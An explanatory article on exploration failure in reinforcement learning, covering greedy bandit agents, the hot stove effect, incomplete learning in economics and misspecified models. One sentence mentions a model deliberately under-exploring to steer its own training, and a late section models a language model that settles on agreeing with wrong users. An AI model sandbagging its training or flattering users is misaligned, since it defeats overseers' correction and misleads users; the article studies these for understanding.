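# Exploration failure in reinforcement learning agents that learn from recent feedback, and oversight designs that prevent it

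## Why an agent learns only about the actions it takes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Engineers have long used it to train programs that play games or steer robots, and developers of language models now use it to train reasoning, tool use and general conduct. The agent receives a score only for the action it took, so it can reject a good action on little evidence and then never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

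A program sends a delivery van to the same depot every morning by one of two roads. The ring road takes 40 minutes. The river road takes 30, except on the rare day when something blocks it. The program tries the ring road on Monday and the river road on Tuesday, when an overturned lorry makes the trip take 70 minutes. From Wednesday on, the program compares 70 with 40 and picks the ring road, which is sensible given only two trips. The ring road keeps taking 40 minutes, as predicted, and the van never takes the river road again, so the program's estimate for that road stays at 70. After 250 working days, this has added about 40 hours of driving. Four ordinary trips on the river road would have lowered its average to 38 minutes, and the program would then have chosen it.

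### The basic terms

The reward is the number that the agent receives after acting. For the van it could be the minutes of driving with a minus sign in front, so that shorter trips score higher. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It may be a small table or a neural network with billions of parameters, and it may leave room for chance, such as "ring road nine times in ten". A value estimate is the agent's current figure for how much reward an action will bring, and the simplest one is an average:

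estimate for an action = total reward received from it ÷ number of times the agent took it

When the van takes the ring road, the total and the count for the river road do not change, so the estimate for the river road, however wrong, stays the same.

The choice between two roads is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several machines, called arms, with unknown payouts, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. In a bandit problem, today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options. When choices do affect later options, researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The value of an action then includes later rewards, usually discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward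 ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value.

In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts out knowing which states and actions exist, but not where the actions lead or what reward they bring. One of the chapter's examples is a game on a grid of 25 squares, with prizes to collect and monsters that damage the agent. A second hit while damaged reduces the agent's reward, and a repair station undoes the damage. The agent isn't told any of this and knows only that there are 250 numbered states and four moves. Visiting the repair station looks useless until the agent discovers that being damaged can lead to lost reward. So an action can look bad even without bad luck, because the agent does not yet take the other actions that would make it lead to reward.

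Greedy choice means always taking the action with the highest current estimate. Exploitation is using what the agent has already learned, and exploration is taking an action partly to learn what it yields. Exploring can mean taking an action that looks worse. On Wednesday morning, for example, trying the river road again would take 30 extra minutes by the program's own figures. As the chapter describes, an agent that never explores may act forever in a way that earlier exploration would have improved, while an agent that always explores never uses what it has learned. Some exploratory actions also do irreversible damage.

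### How choices select the evidence

Supervised learning avoids this problem during training. The learner works through a fixed dataset in which every example comes with its correct answer, and a wrong prediction does not remove the example from the dataset. Suppose the van program received both roads' travel times from the traffic news each day. By Friday evening the river road's average would be 38 minutes, and the program would switch roads on the next working day, even though it is still greedy. Researchers call this full feedback. The term is bandit feedback when the learner sees a result only for the action it chose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) covers full feedback in a separate chapter from the bandit problems.

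In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained supervised and reinforcement learning versions of two small Qwen 2.5 language models to play bandit problems. The supervised versions learned to imitate 32,000 decisions made by UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has seldom tried. The models' own choices could not change this data. For the reinforcement learning version, the model itself played 64 randomly drawn bandit problems for 50 rounds each, producing a batch of 3,200 decisions to train on. The updated model then played 64 new problems to produce the next batch.

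That second procedure is on-policy training, in which the agent learns only from behaviour produced by its current version. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast with supervised learning in *Exploration Hacking*, since the model generates its own training data through exploration. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the agent's choices limit its evidence in two ways. Within a game, the model sees payouts only from the arms it pulls. Across batches, training can strengthen only the ways of playing that the current model happened to produce. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) treats this as the problem of coverage, because most algorithms collect their data with the current policy and it is not obvious that this data is enough to improve it.

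A fixed dataset protects the learner only during training. Once the imitating models had to choose arms themselves, they too depended on the results of their own choices. Chen and colleagues found that agents from both kinds of training were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring too early.

Supervised learning has the same problem when a model's decisions determine which outcomes enter its next training dataset. A lender sees the finances of every applicant but learns about repayment only from those who got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this situation in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* and mention two others like it. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released, and a hospital learns the final diagnosis only for patients it sends for the test.

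### What counts as exploration failure

Exploration failure occurs when an agent stops trying an action while its low estimate of that action is still wrong. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe it as giving up on the good arm before realizing that it is good. They study a platform whose users each make a few choices and pass their results on, but the definition also applies to a single agent. Their formal version has two arms, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. Exploration fails if one arm is better by at least a fixed margin but is pulled no more than a fixed number of times, however long the process runs. They also require that neither arm gives a reward of 1 almost always or almost never. The margin excludes trivial cases. If the river road took 39 and a half minutes, it would matter little that the van never went there.

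In the smallest example, a greedy agent tries each of two arms once. The better arm happens to return 0 and the worse arm returns 1, so the agent pulls the worse arm next. It never switches back, because the first 1 keeps the worse arm's average above 0, while the better arm's average stays at 0. If the better arm returns 1 with probability 0.8 and the worse arm with probability 0.5, this sequence has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. From then on, the agent receives 0.3 less reward per round on average than the better arm would give, forever. Regret is the accumulated shortfall against the best arm, and regret that grows in proportion to time is the usual sign that learning has failed. More initial trials make this failure less likely but don't rule it out. Banihashem and colleagues cite their own earlier result that greedy agents fail with substantial probability even when they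 start with many samples of each arm.

Greedy choice does not always end this way. If each arm always pays the same amount, the agent can find the best one by trying each once. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) examines the harder case, in which the best action depends on circumstances, and works out when a greedy learner is likely to avoid "dropping a good arm". The chances improve with less noise, fewer arms, more initial samples and a wider gap between good and bad arms. In some environments, circumstances vary so much that a greedy agent ends up trying every action without deliberate exploration.

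Repeating one action does not by itself prove exploration failure. Suppose the bridge had closed for good, so that every trip by the river road took 70 minutes. The program would still take the ring road every morning, and it would be right. An observer who sees only the program's choices cannot tell this justified convergence from exploration failure without evidence about the river road. The answer also depends on how much time is left. If the depot is due to close in two days, then even if the program tried the river road and found it faster, it could use that knowledge on only one more trip, so it does well to leave its error uncorrected.

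A good average reward doesn't show that an agent explores enough. Chen and colleagues' trained agents did about as well on average as upper confidence bound (UCB) and other standard algorithms. Some had learned variants of UCB that could permanently drop an arm after a few disappointing results. Dropping arms this way raised the average reward over the rounds that counted in training, but in a minority of games it left the agent stuck on a worse arm.

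A badly chosen reward causes a different problem from exploration failure. If the designers reward short trips and forget to account for the primary school on the shortest street, the van will speed past the school. More exploration would only have found that street sooner. The agent earns plenty of reward, but the reward measures the wrong thing. In exploration failure, the agent earns less reward than it could, and a better description of the goal wouldn't help.

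An agent may also fail to take an action because it is unable to, as when a van is too tall for the bridge on the river road. Inability is harder to define for language models, since a model can in principle produce almost any text with some tiny probability. Jang and colleagues offer a workable test of hidden ability, which counts a model as able if a similar prompt, or a small change to its parameters, brings the behaviour out. By that standard, a model that solves a problem when the question is worded differently has the ability and is failing to use it. A model that would solve it once in ten million attempts is a borderline case, because training that samples a few dozen attempts will almost never produce a success to reinforce.

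A capable model might also under-explore deliberately to influence how training changes it, but the failure discussed here is unintentional.

### The forms it takes

In the van example, the agent stops updating its estimate. One bad result lowers the estimate, so the agent avoids the action and gets no new results that could correct it. Only underestimates persist this way, because an agent that overrates an action will take it and find out. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) discusses this asymmetry under its established name, the hot stove effect. The estimate doesn't have to be a number in a table. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes Gemma 2 language models that played a bandit problem given only the record of past choices. They favoured the best of the few actions tried so far and stopped trying new ones.

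An agent can also go wrong while updating on plentiful data, because its model can be wrong and still fit the data its own actions produce. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a lender whose applicants fall into two groups, one with 90 percent of them and one with 10. All of them would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, θ, which runs from 0 to some maximum. It scores the small group at θ and the large group at −θ, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 0 or more. With any θ above 0, only the small group gets loans. They all repay, so retraining on the results pushes θ up to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model now gives the small group a 99.3 percent chance of repaying and the large group 0.7 percent. Every loan is repaid, as the model predicts, so the lender gets no evidence that the model is wrong about the large group. With repayment data on every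 applicant, retraining would have brought θ to 0, and the lender would have accepted everybody. The model would still have put each applicant's chance of repaying at 50 percent, because it is misspecified and no value of θ can give both groups a high chance.

Many language models are trained by adjusting a policy, a set of probabilities for producing one text or another, rather than a separate estimate for each possible answer. Training raises the probability of answers that scored well. In these models, exploration failure is a loss of variety in the policy, which researchers track with a measure called policy entropy. Jang and colleagues describe the extreme case for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that has the model answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer against the group's average. If the model gives the same answer every time, all the rewards equal the average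 and provide nothing to learn from. Even if the scoring is flawless and the model once occasionally produced better answers, training cannot reinforce them if they no longer appear in the sample.

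## How a few bad rewards can end exploration

The van program stopped using a road after one bad trip. How often this happens, and whether a more careful learner avoids it, depends on how the agent turns rewards into estimates. A case with two actions is small enough to work out exactly.

### An agent with two actions

At every step, an agent chooses between actions A and B. A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives 0, so its average reward is 0.6, which is 0.1 more than A's. The agent doesn't know B's average reward, so it keeps an estimate, Q(B). It chooses greedily, taking B when Q(B) is at least 0.5 and A otherwise.

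After each trial of B, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

Q(B) ← Q(B) + α(r − Q(B))

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The agent adds a share of that error to the estimate, set by the step size α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and Q(B) is 0.6, the correct value. Then B fails, as it does four times in ten. The error is −0.6, so the agent adds a fifth of that, −0.12, and the new estimate is 0.48. That is below 0.5, so the agent switches to A for good, just as the van program settled on the ring road. A single success would have brought the estimate back up to 0.584.

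The agent began with a perfect estimate, and one ordinary reward made it wrong. One reward has this much effect because the update gives recent rewards the most weight. Applied repeatedly, it gives the reward from k trials back a weight of α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.2, the latest reward (k = 0) has a weight of 20 percent, the one before it 16 percent and the one before that 12.8 percent. The last five rewards make up 67 percent of the estimate. The agent's effective memory is about 1/α rewards, or five in this case, however long it has been running.

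With a starting estimate of 0.6, the chance that the agent has dropped B is 40 percent after one trial, about 50 percent after three and 63 percent after six. These figures come from following every possible sequence of successes and failures.

### Why a constant step size always ends in abandonment

The remaining agents drop B later. With α = 0.2, each failure multiplies the estimate by 0.8. The estimate can't be higher than 1, and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, so four failures in a row push it below 0.5, however many successes came before.

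Any four trials of B all fail with probability 0.4^4, or about 2.6 percent. If we divide the agent's trials into consecutive blocks of four, the blocks are independent, so the chance that none of the first n blocks is all failures is 0.974^n. That chance falls below 1 percent after 178 blocks, or 712 trials, and approaches zero as n grows. An agent that keeps trying B will therefore, with probability one, eventually have four failures in a row and stop.

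The same proof works for any constant step size α, because (1 − α)^m is less than 0.5 for a large enough m. The probability of m failures in a row is 0.4^m, which may be tiny but is never zero. A smaller α only makes the agent explore for longer. The proof also overstates how long the agent explores, because a mixture of failures and a few successes can bring the estimate below 0.5 too.

*When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) proves a related result for a learning rule that adjusts the probability of choosing each arm without estimating the arms' rewards. If the step size is constant or shrinks too slowly, the rule has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse arm.

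### What a plain average changes

Suppose the agent instead takes the plain average of all its rewards from B. The step size is then 1/n on the nth trial, so each new reward moves the estimate less than the last one. Four failures after a thousand successes leave the average at 0.996. If the agent kept trying B, the average would settle at 0.6 and dips below 0.5 would eventually stop, so the danger lies in the early trials.

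The average is below 0.5 exactly when B has failed more often than it has succeeded. Let D be the number of successes minus the number of failures. D starts at 0, goes up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one with probability 0.4, and the agent abandons B when D reaches −1. Mathematicians call such a process a random walk. Write h for the chance that the walk ever gets to one below its present level. It can do so at once, with probability 0.4. Otherwise it goes up first, with probability 0.6, and then has to come down two levels, which has probability h × h. So

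h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. If h were 1, the walk would be certain to fall one level from any point, so it would sink without limit. But the walk drifts upwards, so h must be 2/3. An agent that starts with no trials of B, and takes B when the two actions look equal, therefore has a two in three chance of abandoning the better action forever.

The designer could require ten trials of B before the agent may choose for itself. If five succeed, D is 0 and the chance of later abandonment is still 2/3. If six succeed, D is 2, so the walk has to fall three levels and the chance is (2/3)³. Each further success among the ten multiplies the chance by another 4/9.

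| Successes in ten trials | Chance of this result | Chance of abandoning B from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 16.6% | 100% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 66.7% | 13.4% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 29.6% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 21.5% | 13.2% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 12.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 9 or 10 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The products add up to about 41 percent. This total can be checked using a symmetry in the binomial formula, by which the rows from five successes upwards add up to two thirds of the chance of five successes or fewer. That chance is 36.7 percent, so those rows contribute 24.5 percent. The rows below five contribute another 16.6, which brings the total to 41.1. The same shortcut gives about 3.5 percent for a hundred required trials. Required trials therefore help, but ten are too few for a gap of 0.1.

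An average just under 0.5 does as much harm as an average of zero, so the probability of failure is thousands of times higher than the chance that B pays nothing in all ten trials, which is about 1 in 10,000. Slivkins makes the same point in an exercise on two arms with unknown payouts. The reader has to prove that, for a fixed number of initial trials, the chance of never returning to the better arm is at least proportional to the gap between the arms. This bound is much stronger than the one from an unbroken run of zeros.

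### When the alternative is uncertain too

All the figures so far assume that A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Suppose A instead gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent estimates its value with the same step size of 0.2. Four zeros in a row bring A's estimate to 0.41 or less. If Q(B) is still at 0.48, the agent goes back to B. Because the step size is constant, A's estimate never settles, so a run of zeros from A eventually sends the agent back to B. The agent can spend long stretches on the worse action, but it doesn't get stuck there permanently.

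If the agent uses plain averages, A's rewards may never be bad enough to make it stop choosing A. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy agent can get trapped on an inferior "decoy" arm. In the proof, this happens when the initial rewards from all the other arms mislead the agent and the decoy's average stays close to its true value in every later round. These two events are independent because they concern different arms, so the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. This is smaller than the chance of early bad luck alone, but still above zero.

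With more arms, an early success on another arm is more likely to make the agent abandon the best one. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) shows that a greedy agent that starts by pulling each arm once never returns to an arm that failed, as long as another arm succeeded. Suppose one arm succeeds with probability 0.6 and nine others succeed with probability 0.5. The best arm fails its first pull 40 percent of the time, and at least one of the others is almost certain to succeed, so the agent abandons the best arm after a single pull in just under 40 percent of cases.

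How much reward an agent loses by dropping an arm too early depends on which arms remain. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) argues that greedy choice can do well with a large number of arms, since the agent then gets some exploration "for free". The paper also gives a small example in which greedy choice misses the best arm with probability at least 1 percent, yet has no regret after the initial pulls with probability 81 percent. Because most runs look flawless, a handful of test runs would probably not reveal the few that fail, which keep losing reward at a constant rate.

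### The hot stove effect

Researchers on organizations described this pattern before it became a concern for AI systems. People and firms often seem averse to risk and change, a tendency usually attributed to their character. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that the habit of repeating what has worked produces the same behaviour by itself, because it is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. The name "hot stove effect" refers to Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either.

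In the two-action example, B is the risky option. The agent ends up preferring a safe 0.5 to a gamble worth 0.6 on average, even though neither its reward nor its update rule penalizes risk. An observer might well conclude that someone had trained it to be cautious.

Denrell and March also find that the bias weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. However, these traits also keep the learner longer on options that really are poor.

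Evidence from people broadly supports the hot stove effect. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this line of research, reports experiments in which people take fewer risks as they gain experience, because the chance of having met at least one bad result grows with time. People also underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who trusts nobody never finds out who would have deserved it. The summary cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin in which managers who had earlier worked at firms that went bankrupt or had other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but living through a bankruptcy could also make a manager dislike debt for other reasons. The summary adds that friends and bosses counteract the effect in ordinary life by repeatedly pushing people into activities they would have avoided.

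### Sampling less is enough

Many agents choose an action less often rather than dropping it completely. Denrell later extended the theory to such learners in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his basic case, a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. If the average of the two is positive, it draws ten more. Otherwise, it draws one more. It then takes the simple average of all the payoffs.

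Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. If the learner then draws ten more, each with an expected value of zero, the expected overall average falls to 1/6. If the first two average −1 and the learner draws only one more, the expected average is still −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later payoffs dilute the bad ones less. With payoffs that have a standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7 percent of learners end up below zero. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation. It would disappear if the learner decided in advance how many payoffs to draw.

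Denrell proves that the bias also arises under the update rule from the two-action example. Suppose α = 0.2 and B's true value is 0.60, but one agent estimates it at 0.48 and another at 0.72, so both are wrong by 0.12. If the first agent tries B once more and the second tries it ten more times, the first agent's error shrinks to 0.096 on average and the second's to 0.013.

Unlike the greedy agent, which never corrects its mistake, a learner that still tries B now and then keeps getting feedback that slowly corrects its estimate. Denrell notes that when the estimate is an average, the bias fades as samples accumulate.

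### Learners that weigh the evidence correctly

The learners above trust an average of three payoffs as much as an average of twelve, though it deserves less trust. This crude handling of evidence may seem to explain why they stop exploring. A Bayesian learner takes sample size into account. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as results come in, so a small sample changes them only a little.

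Denrell found that when options really are drawn from the prior, such learners' beliefs are unbiased on average, but most individual learners still end up with beliefs that are too low. He simulated ten million of them with a prior centred on zero, again drawing two payoffs first and then ten or one. With moderate noise, 53.4 percent finished with a belief below zero, and with noisier payoffs 57.7 percent did. The average stays unbiased because the pessimists have seen less and so hold milder beliefs, while the optimists are fewer but hold beliefs further from zero. Checking only the average belief of a thousand such agents would therefore not reveal the problem.

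These learners follow a fixed rule about how much to sample. An ideal agent would choose its trials by calculating what it could learn from each one and what that knowledge would be worth later, but even this agent can abandon the better action.

In a variant of this example, the agent knows that B is either good, giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, or broken, never giving a reward. It considers the two equally likely. It discounts future rewards by 0.9 per step, and all values below are on a scale where 0.5 means receiving 0.5 at every step forever. Trying B once and then choosing whichever action looks better is worth 0.507, slightly more than the 0.5 from A, so the agent tries B. If B gives no reward, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that B is good to 2/7, or 29 percent. Trying B again would then be worth no more than 0.493, even if one more trial were sure to reveal whether B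 is good. The agent therefore switches to A and never tries B again. Since a good B gives no reward on 40 percent of first trials, 40 percent of ideal agents facing a good B abandon it after one attempt.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with deterministic rewards. The agent is a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming and spreads the other half over the possible values of i, with 1/4 on step 0 and less on each later step. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

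At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the ideal agent has to explore at some point. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, that rules out every i up to 100. The chance that the action will ever pay drops to 1/103, and one more trial is worth at most 0.455. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an ideal agent that has explored this late will not explore again, so it will not find out if the action starts to pay at step 500.

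A failure well before step 100 can also end exploration. A trial loses the agent half a point now but could gain it half a point at every later step, so at a discount factor of 0.9 a trial is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 1 in 11. After a failure at step m, the total remaining chance is 1/(m + 3), which falls to 1 in 11 by step 8.

### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists reached the same conclusion in the 1970s by studying a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated each possible price as an arm of a bandit problem. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that he asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. With a finite set of prices and discounted profits, the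 seller is not, in general, certain to learn it. Economists call this failure to learn "incomplete learning".

In discounted bandit problems, even an optimal strategy can stop exploring permanently. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* cites a 1992 result by Banks and Sundaram that whenever such a strategy picks an arm, it has a positive probability of staying with that arm forever.

Learning can also stop without any bad luck. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. On one curve, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and the best price is about 0.78. On the other, it is 0.8 − 0.3p, and the best price is about 1.33. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50 percent chance of a sale. A seller who is two-thirds sure of the flatter curve and wants the highest expected revenue from the next customer will charge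 exactly 1. Because both curves predict the same chance of a sale at that price, the customer's decision doesn't change the seller's belief, and the next price is 1 again. The seller keeps losing 6 percent of its potential revenue if the flatter curve is correct, or 8 percent if the steeper one is, and can't detect the loss from its sales.

This seller considers only the next sale, which Harrison and colleagues say is common among companies that set prices analytically. They prove that the seller's prices can converge to the uninformative price. They also report that McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen to a seller who plans ahead optimally, if it discounts future profits.

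### When stopping is the right decision

These ideal agents arguably do nothing wrong. Among agents whose first trial of B fails, five in seven face a broken B and would waste every further trial. The other two in seven are unlucky, but they follow the policy that is best on average. As with the van whose depot is about to close, more knowledge isn't worth seeking when getting it would lose more reward than it would bring. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide, as it may, that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never resolved the question. The case for stopping is even stronger when a trial can do irreversible damage.

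This is a good reply, but it justifies stopping only for agents that have compared what they would lose by exploring with what they could gain. The greedy agent never makes that comparison, so the ideal agent's justification doesn't apply to it. When Q(B) falls to 0.48, the greedy agent stops trying B, even though by its own estimates one more trial would lower its expected reward by only 0.02. If B is really worth 0.6 and a thousand steps remain, finding that out would add about 100 to its total reward.

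When an agent does make the comparison, the result depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In the example where B is either good or broken, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the ideal agent persist until B has failed three times in a row. Its chance of abandoning a good B drops from 40 percent to 6.4 percent. If a designer picks 0.9 because it makes training easier and then runs the system for years, the agent will stop exploring far too early by the designer's own standards, even though it makes no error in reasoning.

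The calculation can also leave out people who would gain from the knowledge. On the platform that Banihashem and colleagues study, trying a doubtful option may not be worthwhile for a user with three choices left, even if the result would greatly benefit the thousands of users who come afterwards. Banihashem and colleagues cite results showing that such failures to explore persist when users are Bayesian, mildly optimistic or mildly pessimistic.

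Finally, the reply assumes that the agent's prior is accurate. Suppose that B is broken in only one case out of twenty, but the agent starts from even odds. After a failed first trial, it puts the chance that B is good at 29 percent and stops trying it. B is actually good for 88 percent of the agents that stop at this point.

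## How a wrong model keeps confirming itself

An agent that starts with the wrong odds on B would correct them with more trials of B. But when no setting of an agent's model matches the environment, the mistake may persist even with more data. Economists study both situations as equilibria, in which beliefs and behaviour no longer cause each other to change.

### Beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

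*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines the simpler case for players in a game. Each player makes the best moves given their beliefs about the other players. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. The false beliefs can last as long as the game does because no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

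The van program's belief about the river road also confirms itself, because the program's choices test only its prediction for the ring road, which is correct. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, point out that this can happen even when an agent's model is adequate. The van program can represent the possibility that the river road takes 30 minutes, and it lacks only the trips that would reveal this.

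### When no setting of the model is right

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to agents with misspecified models. They built on a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk, which showed that when the truth is not among the possibilities a Bayesian learner considers, the learner generally settles on the one that fits the data best. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, weighted by how often each outcome really occurs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's true probability and the probability the model gives it. A perfect model scores zero, and a model scores badly if it gives a low probability to something that happens often.

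Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The best fit is 0.6, and with enough tosses the learner becomes practically certain of it. If it instead considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, its belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

The coin lands the same way whatever the learner does. When actions affect the data, the best fit depends on the actions too, and a loop results:

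1. The agent acts, and its actions determine what data it gets.
2. It finds the setting of its model that best fits this data.
3. It chooses the actions that look best under that setting.

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the third step returns the same actions that produced the data. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's choices converge to a single action, that action must satisfy this condition. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) applies the same approach to agents whose choices affect their later options.

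One example in their 2026 chapter is a worker who overrates his own ability. His average output is the sum of his ability and effort, multiplied by a rate of return that he has to learn. Suppose his ability is 2 but he is certain it is 4, and the true return is 3. Suppose also that extra effort gets harder at a rate that makes his best effort equal to the return he believes in. If he starts with the correct return, he puts in an effort of 3 and expects an output of (4 + 3) × 3 = 21, but he gets (2 + 3) × 3 = 15. Because he is certain of his ability, he blames the return and lowers his estimate of it to 15/7, or about 2.1. He then works less, which lowers his output and his estimate again.

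The process ends when his effort and his estimate of the return are both 2. His model then predicts an output of (4 + 2) × 2 = 12, and he actually gets (2 + 2) × 3 = 12. His prediction is right on average, but he puts in a third less effort than he should.

Exploration would help him only a little. If he tried an effort of 3 again, he would expect 14, get 15, and notice the discrepancy. But as long as he is sure that his ability is 4, no single return fits both levels of effort. Even if he worked at an effort of 3 every day, his best-fitting estimate of the return would be 2.1, not 3.

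Planning ahead doesn't reliably prevent this either. Esponda and Pouzo consider an action that is the only best choice under every belief that fits that action's results equally well. They show that once an agent's beliefs come close to these, the action's apparent advantage outweighs anything the agent expects to learn from trying another. Even an agent that values future knowledge then repeats the action, and the results will very probably keep its beliefs where they are. The chapter also cites cases in which agents that plan ahead keep seeing some benefit in experimenting and never settle, although short-sighted agents would.

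Some agents with a misspecified model never settle on one action. In an example that goes back to Nyarko (1991), a seller can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. He assumes demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but he considers only lines that are less steep than the true one. After many sales at 2, his best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100, so he raises the price. After many sales at 10, his best-fitting lines predict at least 26 sales at the low price, which would earn over 50, so he lowers it again, and the cycle repeats forever.

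### A sycophantic agent with one parameter

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI systems. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In each round, a user says something false and the agent either agrees or answers honestly. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its response wins approval and 0 otherwise.

The agent's model of approval has a single parameter, θ. In the model, users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. Any evidence that they approve of one therefore counts equally against the other, and the agent can't represent users who usually approve of both.

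Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreeing answers and 80 percent of honest ones. The first rate calls for a θ of 0.6 and the second for a θ of 0.2, so the agent has to compromise. Under its model, an approved agreement has probability θ, and so does a rejected honest answer. Every other result has probability 1 − θ. The best-fitting θ is therefore the combined share of approved agreements and rejected honest answers in the data. If s is the share of answers in which the agent agrees, then

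θ = 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.4s

The agent prefers agreeing when θ is above 0.5, which happens when s is above 0.75. So an agent that agrees more than three quarters of the time will keep agreeing.

An agent that always agrees arrives at a θ of 0.6. It expects 60 percent approval and gets it. It also expects honesty to win approval only 40 percent of the time, half the true rate, but it never finds out. An agent that always answers honestly arrives at a θ of 0.2 and stays honest, so both habits are equilibria. Xu and colleagues work out what happens for every combination of approval rates. Leaving out the borderline cases, the results are:

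| Approval of agreeing | Approval of honesty | Behaviour of the one-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below half | Above half | Settles on honesty |
| Above half | Below half | Settles on agreeing |
| Above half | Above half | Can settle on either |
| Below half | Below half | Switches back and forth |

In the last case, whichever answer the agent has been giving mostly fails, and each failure is evidence for the other answer, much as with the seller's two prices. The same equations describe hallucination if the agent is choosing between a fluent false answer and a less polished true one.

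Xu and colleagues compare this agent with one whose model is correct, which answers honestly whenever honesty wins more approval. They attribute the difference to misspecification, but their comparison agent also knows both approval rates from the start. An agent that had to learn two separate rates, and never tried honesty, could underrate it forever, just as the greedy agent underrates B. An agent can therefore get stuck without misspecification, but misspecification makes a stuck agent much harder to free by exploration.

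### How much exploration frees the agent

The following figures are calculated from Xu and colleagues' lemma; the paper does not report them. Suppose a rule makes the agent answer honestly in one round out of ten, chosen at random. Then s is 0.9 and θ is 0.56, so the agent still prefers agreeing. With honest answers in one round out of five, θ is 0.52. In the agent's own data, honest answers then win approval 80 percent of the time and agreeing only 60 percent, yet the agent still expects agreeing to do better. As long as honest answers make up less than 25 percent of the data, the agent goes back to agreeing whenever it chooses for itself, even after a million rounds.

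A burst of honest answers can work if the agent fits its model only to recent rounds. If it keeps the last ten rounds and three of them were honest, s is 0.7 and the expected θ is 0.48. With only ten results, θ also depends heavily on luck. The chance that it ends up below 0.5 is 42 percent after a burst of three honest answers, 64 percent after five and 97 percent after ten. Once θ is below 0.5, the agent prefers honesty, and its memory fills with honest answers that mostly win approval. Ten honest answers in a row have only a 0.6 percent chance of pushing θ back above 0.5.

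An agent that weights its whole history equally needs a far longer burst of honest answers. After a thousand agreeing answers, s falls below 0.75 only after 334 honest ones in a row. Ten would lower θ only from 0.6 to 0.596.

A short memory also lets the agent escape its wrong model by chance, without any burst. In any given ten rounds, an agent that always agrees has a 17 percent chance of getting four or fewer approvals, which is few enough to make it try honesty. But a short memory also made the two-action agent abandon B.

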